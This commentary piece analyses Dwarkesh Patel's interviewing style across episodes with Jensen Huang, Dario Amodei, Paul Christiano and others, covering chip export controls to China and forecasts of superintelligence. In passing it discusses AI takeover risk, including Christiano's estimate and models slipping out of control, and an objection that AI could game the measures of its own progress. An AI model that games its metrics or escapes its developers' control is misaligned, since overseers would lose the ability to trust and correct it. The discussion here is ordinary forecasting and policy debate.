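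Huang also said near the end that nobody was advocating "all or nothing", and that the United States should always have the best chips, have the most of them and get them first. Patel could then have asked how many chips Huang would sell to China and how far behind the newest generation they should be, but he didn't.

Patel also didn't bring up the shortage of chips, although Huang had agreed in the first hour that demand exceeded supply. Mowshowitz, who owns Nvidia shares, considers the shortage decisive because, while Nvidia can sell everything it makes, a chip that goes to China is one that an American company doesn't get. He thought Patel was perhaps partly at fault for focusing on cyberattacks and leaving out the other reasons a country might want more compute.

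### Persisting or moving on

Most of the commentators thought Patel did better than Huang. Kantrowitz (2026) wrote in *Jensen's Puzzling Logic* that Huang lost his "calm veneer" and that his answers fell flat. Smith said Patel pressed on specific points while still giving Huang room to talk. Smith added that Patel usually tries to draw guests out and rarely debates them like this. Mowshowitz thought it was unavoidable, and often revealing, that the two kept returning to the same points. ChinaTalk also credited Huang for agreeing to the interview and for continuing the argument when Patel offered him a way out.

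The blog post *Dwarkesh, Lex, & Ezra* asks whether nearly 40 minutes of this made a good podcast. Its author prefers Ezra Klein, who almost never seems to object to the same thing twice. If a guest repeats a weak answer, Klein moves on and lets the audience notice. This keeps the guest comfortable and leaves more time for subjects the guest can teach listeners about. The author felt that Patel's persistence had kept listeners from hearing the rest of Huang's thinking.

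There is some support for this in the first hour. Huang admitted, without Patel having to argue for it, that Nvidia had missed its chance to become an early investor in Anthropic because he hadn't understood how much compute the company would need. Google and Amazon invested instead, and Anthropic built its models on their chips. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, thought this admission was more interesting than the whole debate about exports.

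Even so, if Patel had strictly limited himself to one objection, he would have missed both the "two different statements" challenge and Huang's reply. That exchange was worth having, but perhaps it should have come sooner. Patel already had most of what he needed for the challenge from Huang's first long answer, where Huang said that China had plenty of chips and also that it was essential to keep the world's developers on American ones. Patel could have skipped the uranium comparison and gone straight to the challenge.

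A listener who commented on the episode also suggested restating Huang's view as a question. Patel could have asked whether Huang believed that selling chips to China wouldn't speed up its AI work, because Chinese factories would otherwise make up the difference. The listener expected that Huang would have had to concede that the sales would speed it up. Patel did something similar once, when he said Huang's argument seemed to be that China had energy ready and needed chips to use it. Huang added, "And they're good at manufacturing." It was one of the few moments when they were working on the same argument. Patel could then have asked how many chips Chinese factories could make in a year, which would have given them a number to discuss.

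### What can be said for Huang

Some listeners thought Huang had the better case, or at least a good one. In the blog post *Adults and children* (2026), one listener enjoyed hearing him beat down arguments they considered simplistic, and complained that Patel talks too fast. They thought Huang had good points about the controls pushing Huawei to build a rival set of AI technologies, which might come to dominate the global south. They also agreed that American and Chinese researchers need more contact, but were unsure who was right about the chips.

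Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang ‘nearly lost his composure’ when pressed* highlights his comparison with x86 and Arm, older chip designs that have lasted because replacing them takes enormous time and effort. Wildeford considered this Huang's strongest argument but thought it worked against him, since developers already depend on Nvidia's software without further sales to China. Miessler (2026), in *Jensen vs. Dwarkesh on China Chips*, accepted that it is good to keep a rival country reliant on American technology, but objected that Huang kept repeating this when Patel asked about the immediate danger.

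Huang never challenged a weak point in Patel's argument, the assumption that reaching a hacking ability a little earlier is very valuable. ChinaTalk supports the controls but doubts that such a lead lasts long, because the other side can take important systems off the internet and use separate, secure networks. Huang instead said that dialogue would prevent attacks, which was much easier to dismiss. ChinaTalk says that when Barack Obama tried to negotiate limits on hacking with Xi Jinping, the truce lasted maybe three months.

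Huang also couldn't speak as freely as a researcher can. ChinaTalk points out that he had to make his case without upsetting investors, the Chinese government or Donald Trump. If he had plainly admitted that Nvidia's chips would make China more dangerous, anyone campaigning for tighter controls could have quoted him. His refusal to do so is therefore weak evidence of what he privately believes, and these pressures limit what an interviewer can learn by asking again.

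### Whose view Patel was arguing

Patel opened the subject by saying that he didn't know what he thought about selling chips to China, but he likes to play devil's advocate with his guests. He had argued against export controls when he interviewed Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who supports them, and he gave this habit as his reason for defending them to Huang. ChinaTalk found his approach far more interesting than that of Ben Thompson, the only podcaster who had asked Huang about chip exports before, because Thompson told Huang how much he agreed with him.

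Mowshowitz believes that Patel mostly meant what he argued, with some uncertainty. Patel did sound committed as the debate went on, at one point asking to "make my argument for myself". Huang treated the position as Patel's own throughout, referring to "your policy" and "your philosophy". Whether Patel meant it matters for finding a crux, because someone who is only testing a position has no conclusion of his own to give up. Patel had said he hadn't made up his mind, so Huang could hardly ask what would change it.

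Huang also accused Patel of being fixated on "that one company", meaning Anthropic, and of wanting to sacrifice the chip industry for its benefit. Patel had taken his main example from Anthropic and quoted Amodei comparing chip sales to arming North Korea. But as Mowshowitz says, Patel's argument applies equally to OpenAI, Google and xAI, and Anthropic mostly doesn't use Nvidia's chips.

Sriram Krishnan, a technology investor whom the Trump administration had appointed as an AI adviser, predicted that people who expected the leading labs to build human-level AI or superintelligence within a few years would sympathise with Patel in the interview, and everyone else with Huang. Mowshowitz agreed that this was a major factor in people's reactions but thought Huang's case failed either way, since compute already matters for the economy and for security. Smith's criticisms don't depend on superintelligence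 either.

Patel came close to the same point. He said that China might out-manufacture everybody eventually, but that there were "these few critical years" first. When Huang asked which years he meant, Patel said the next few, when models would be able to carry out these cyberattacks. Huang replied that this made it even more important for the world's AI to run on American technology, and Patel went back to asking how that would prevent an attack. He never asked what Huang expected AI to be able to do by 2030. If Krishnan is right, Huang's answer would have explained more of their disagreement than anything he said about Huawei.

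## Whether he presses every guest equally, and when he uses other formats

Anyone who sided with Huang could ask whether Patel would have pressed a supporter of export controls as hard. Patel told Huang he had already done so with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Patel published that interview in February 2026, two months before Huang's.

### Seven follow-ups for Dario Amodei

Amodei calls the AI he expects soon a "country of geniuses in a data center". Patel asked why the United States and China shouldn't both have one. After they clarified the question, Patel followed up seven times before changing the subject.

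Amodei first talked about war. If attacking is easier than defending, either country could destroy everything. Two AI powers might also be less stable than two nuclear powers, because each might expect to win. Suppose both want something worth 100. If each believes it has a 90% chance of winning a fight, neither will settle for much less than 90, so no division of the 100 will satisfy both.

Patel objected that this was an argument against letting AI spread to anyone. Amodei agreed that AI would spread eventually, but he wanted democracies to be in the stronger position when countries negotiated the rules.

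Patel then questioned whether there would be such a moment. He said their interview three years earlier had aged poorly because he kept assuming a decisive turning point was two or three years away, whereas AI had kept improving and spreading. Amodei didn't know what the critical moment would be, or whether there would be only one. But he expected at least a window in which AI gave one country or coalition a large security advantage. His view probably depended on this window, since a short lead would matter much less without it. Patel didn't ask what would change Amodei's mind about it. With Huang, Patel took Amodei's side of the same question and argued from a "few critical years", which supports his claim that he plays devil's advocate.

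Patel next objected to a line in Amodei's essay "The Adolescence of Technology", which says that people can't accept autocracy once powerful AI exists. Patel took this to mean that the Chinese Communist Party could not stay in power. Amodei said he had been exploring that view and didn't necessarily endorse it. He hoped AI would make dictatorship obsolete, as industrialisation had made feudalism obsolete. When Patel asked why democracy might not become obsolete instead, Amodei said, "Right, it could go either way."

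Patel also argued that the West had traded with China since the 1970s and 1980s even though China was authoritarian, and that more than a billion people were much better off as a result. Amodei said he would sell cures for diseases to authoritarian countries, but not chips or data centres. He agreed with Patel that AI's effect on such governments was very unpredictable.

In his last follow-up, Patel asked whether withholding chips was worth the lost benefits to both countries. Amodei replied that powerful AI would make growth easy, while political freedom and a fair distribution of wealth would remain hard, so policy should concentrate on those. That may explain why the United States could do without the trade, but in this reply Amodei said little about the Chinese people who would miss out on the benefits, whom Patel had mentioned first.

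So Patel's claim to Huang was accurate. Amodei made concessions on several predictions but none on chips. His concessions made the exchange less repetitive than the one with Huang, because each gave Patel something new to ask about.

Patel did leave one remark unchallenged. Just before the exchange, Amodei had called the arguments against export controls "fishy" and said the United States sold the chips because so much money was at stake. Patel didn't ask which arguments he meant, or whether Anthropic gains when its Chinese competitors have fewer chips. He also didn't raise the argument Huang would later make, that Chinese developers would switch to Huawei.

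Patel was more direct about Anthropic's conduct elsewhere in the interview. He asked why Anthropic had opposed a ten-year federal ban on state AI laws when a Tennessee bill would make it an offence to train AI to provide emotional support. Amodei called the bill "dumb" but thought it would be crazy to stop states from acting for ten years when there was no federal plan. Patel also asked who should set the principles in Claude's constitution, since Anthropic can rewrite it at any time. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*, picked out a different admission from the interview, that the company struggles to balance safety with profits.

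### Paul Christiano's warning

Patel took a different approach with Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who had made the olympiad forecast with Yudkowsky. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined OpenAI's board, though he spoke as a private citizen. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) began by asking him to assess the situation.

Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development didn't slow. He put the risk of AI taking over in that year closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. He wanted the labs to pause work on better algorithms until they could protect their models and research from theft, because otherwise China could steal a partly developed superintelligence. American labs would then be unable to slow down, even if there were clear signs that their models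 were getting out of control.

Patel's first two follow-ups asked Christiano what kind of risk he meant and how large it was. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, wrote that "more than usual" the episode gave the guest a chance to explain his perspective and deliver an urgent message. Mowshowitz meant this as a recommendation, and called what Christiano said an excellent speech.

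The obvious grounds for doubting the forecast came up mostly in the last 40 of the 99 minutes:

- Christiano and Patel discussed whether a superintelligence would be good at learning from experience in the real world. Patel's main reason for doubting fast progress in December 2025 had been that AI couldn't learn on the job.
- They spent almost 11 minutes on the "sim-to-real gap", the loss of ability when a system trained in artificial settings has to work in real ones. Christiano thought that an AI trained entirely inside a data centre could still be too capable for people to control.
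- Patel also brought up revenue. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, had found that AI progress had doubled in speed, yet AI revenue was growing more slowly. If the models were really improving so much faster, one might expect customers to be spending more.

Commercial interest doesn't explain the difference between these interviews very well. Huang and Amodei both ran companies with a stake in export controls, and Patel pressed them both. Christiano sat on an AI company's board, but he was asking such companies to hold back.

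The technical depth of the subject might explain more of the difference in how hard Patel presses his guests. He could argue with Amodei about trade and dictatorship without specialist knowledge, whereas he lacked some of the figures he needed to challenge Huang. But he had been studying Christiano's subject for months.

By then Patel also agreed with much of what Christiano said. Three days before the episode, he had published his own prediction of superintelligence by 2030. In August, while he was still sceptical, he had debated recursive self-improvement with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. The difference between the two conversations fits the idea that Patel presses guests less when he agrees with them, although Christiano also had a warning that took time to explain.

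### A host with a published forecast

Patel had argued the other side in earlier essays. In June 2025 he published "Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner" (AGI is AI with the general abilities of a person). In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he was "moderately bearish in the short term". In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) says that earlier that year he would still have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind over three months of debating the question, on and off the podcast, and watching AI's progress in mathematics.

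His reasoning changed less than his forecast did. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt* summarizes his older view as holding that AI learns a task only when it can train on many well-specified examples with checkable results, so progress would be limited. In the November essay he still thinks AI does best where results are checkable, but he now puts AI research in that category. A lab can measure whether a change makes training more efficient or a model smarter without a new theory to explain why. His belief that AI research has checkable results is therefore close to a crux in the strict sense, because without it his older view would lead him to expect slow progress again.

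Patel once asked Amodei why LLMs, which know so much about so many fields, weren't connecting ideas to make discoveries. AI systems have since done this repeatedly in mathematics, and in the essay he treats this as a preview of what they will do in AI research.

Some people thought Patel should have revised his forecast sooner. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, discusses him along with several others who changed their forecasts that month, after METR's report on Anthropic. Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the changes but thought many of them were overdue. He also worried that some people were now overreacting.

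On 24 November, Patel answered objections from his critics, which his general manager, Max Farrens, read out. A reader called Jim asked whether Patel had a real job in which he used AI every day. Jim said that he did, and that he wasn't seeing anything like what Patel described. Patel replied that he used AI daily and that whether he had a real job was "debatable". He agreed that current models are worse than people at almost everything, and said he had spent a year and a half arguing that their poor learning holds them back. His forecast depends on models becoming good at AI research first. He thinks a single year could then bring as much progress as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. Jim's experience at work is therefore compatible with the forecast, and to refute the forecast he would have to show that AI research is like his job.

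Cindy Wu made the more damaging objection. She argued that before an AI can improve a measure of progress, someone has to define one that it can't game, and that this is most of the work of building AGI. Patel split her objection into whether good measures exist and whether AI can produce the training data. As measures, he suggested testing how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether it could discover general relativity from writing that ends in 1700. These are real tests, but his split left out Wu's worry that an AI could game the measure.

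Farrens then said he still didn't understand the answer about data. Patel cited a study he had paid for, which compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the improvement than better designs did, and most of the gains in data came from filtering and synthetic text. Patel argued that machine learning researchers can filter data and generate synthetic text without expertise in any other field, so an AI that does research could too.

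Patel's pressing was useful here, although Farrens had helped write the essay and the critics weren't there to reply. A host with a declared view can still test the opposing one, and Patel is unusually well prepared to do so because he had argued for it himself a few months earlier. It is harder for him to notice when his own answer has changed the objection, and he needs an opponent present for that.

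### Letting guests question each other

Patel had tried providing one in August 2023, when he moderated a 90-minute debate between Yudkowsky and George Hotz, a programmer and entrepreneur. Hotz challenged Yudkowsky's position, Yudkowsky defended it, and Patel intervened little. Miessler (2023), in *Thoughts on the Eliezer vs. Hotz AI Safety Debate*, enjoyed it but complained that the two men never isolated their disagreements. He wanted them to take one disagreement at a time, state their positions, hear a rebuttal and decide whether they had resolved it before moving on.

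*Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky* suggests that the two men disagreed about whether AI could suddenly improve itself, but they passed over this quickly and argued about the strategies of superhuman agents instead. A reader commenting on *Summary of and thoughts on the Hotz Yudkowsky debate* saw a crux in the part about AIs cooperating by reading each other's source code, and asked how one AI could know that the code it received was the code the other was running. A more active moderator might have stopped Hotz and Yudkowsky at either point.

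Patel gave more direction to a panel in September 2026. For *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he brought together three friends whose companies were open enough to let them speak on the record: John Schulman of Thinking Machines, Beren Millidge of Zyphra and Charlie O'Neill of Baseten. He asked them to suppose that superintelligence has not transformed the world by 2036, and to give the most likely technical reason. He excluded wars and bans, so they had to look for weaknesses in the technology.

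Millidge suggested that models might master everything people can turn into a training task and still fail outside those tasks, though he thought this unlikely. O'Neill wondered how far today's methods are from the best possible learner. Schulman said that models keep running into bottlenecks where their judgement is weaker, so writing far more code doesn't make a researcher 100 times as productive. The arithmetic is simple. If AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, then:

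overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Making half the work 100 times as fast makes the whole job only about twice as fast, and doing the same for 90% of the work makes it about nine times as fast. An intelligence explosion therefore requires AI to speed up nearly every part of research. Schulman said he agreed with Millidge, and all three began by making the same case, so this part of the episode was less of a debate than its title suggests.

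Patel expected Kokotajlo and Erdil to debate that November. He had interviewed them in separate episodes in 2025. Dwarkesh Podcast's *2027 Intelligence Explosion* included 25 minutes on whether such an explosion would happen, and its *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* presented Erdil's much slower forecast. The two were also due to meet on an October 2026 panel hosted by Jane Street, a trading firm. Patel (2026) advertised the panel in the sponsor notes for *Noam Brown*, and Jane Street also sponsored the November episode. The September panel's sponsors included Grok Bot, a product of the AI developer xAI. Patel says his team uses it to suggest edits.

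When Patel proposed timelines as the crux, Erdil said the main difference was how much each side believed in a "software-only singularity", in which AIs keep finding much better ways to use a fixed supply of computing power and data. Kokotajlo thought AI research was slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation of work was 2040.

They still agreed on a good deal of policy, including that the United States should stop antagonising China if superintelligence will require a global treaty. A simple model shows how this is possible. Suppose a policy causes a loss of C but prevents a loss of L if an intelligence explosion comes before 2029, which has probability p. The policy is worth adopting when p is greater than C/L. If making a serious plan causes a loss of 1 and prevents a loss of 20, the threshold is 5%, and both Erdil's 20% and Kokotajlo's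 50% are above it. If an immediate pause causes a loss of 6 and prevents the same loss of 20, the threshold is 30%, which only Kokotajlo's estimate exceeds.

Timelines are therefore a crux for policies that require large sacrifices but not for those that require small ones. Erdil did think it was too early to pause. But the size of L also matters, and it depends on how well powerful AIs would treat people, which Patel called another important crux. The episode's subtitle quotes a further reason against pausing now, that people still wouldn't understand what was at stake, and this objection would apply even if timelines were shorter.

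Having both guests there helped Patel get their views right. When he introduced Kokotajlo as believing that AI would probably kill everyone within a few years, Kokotajlo said that this wasn't his view. But when two guests agree, neither has much reason to press the other, so the host has to do it. Patel had also joined the argument himself by opening with his own case and Christiano's, which left Erdil answering three people. Patel's own forecast depends most on the claim that AI research is checkable, but this was the last topic of the episode, after the guests had made their predictions for 2027.
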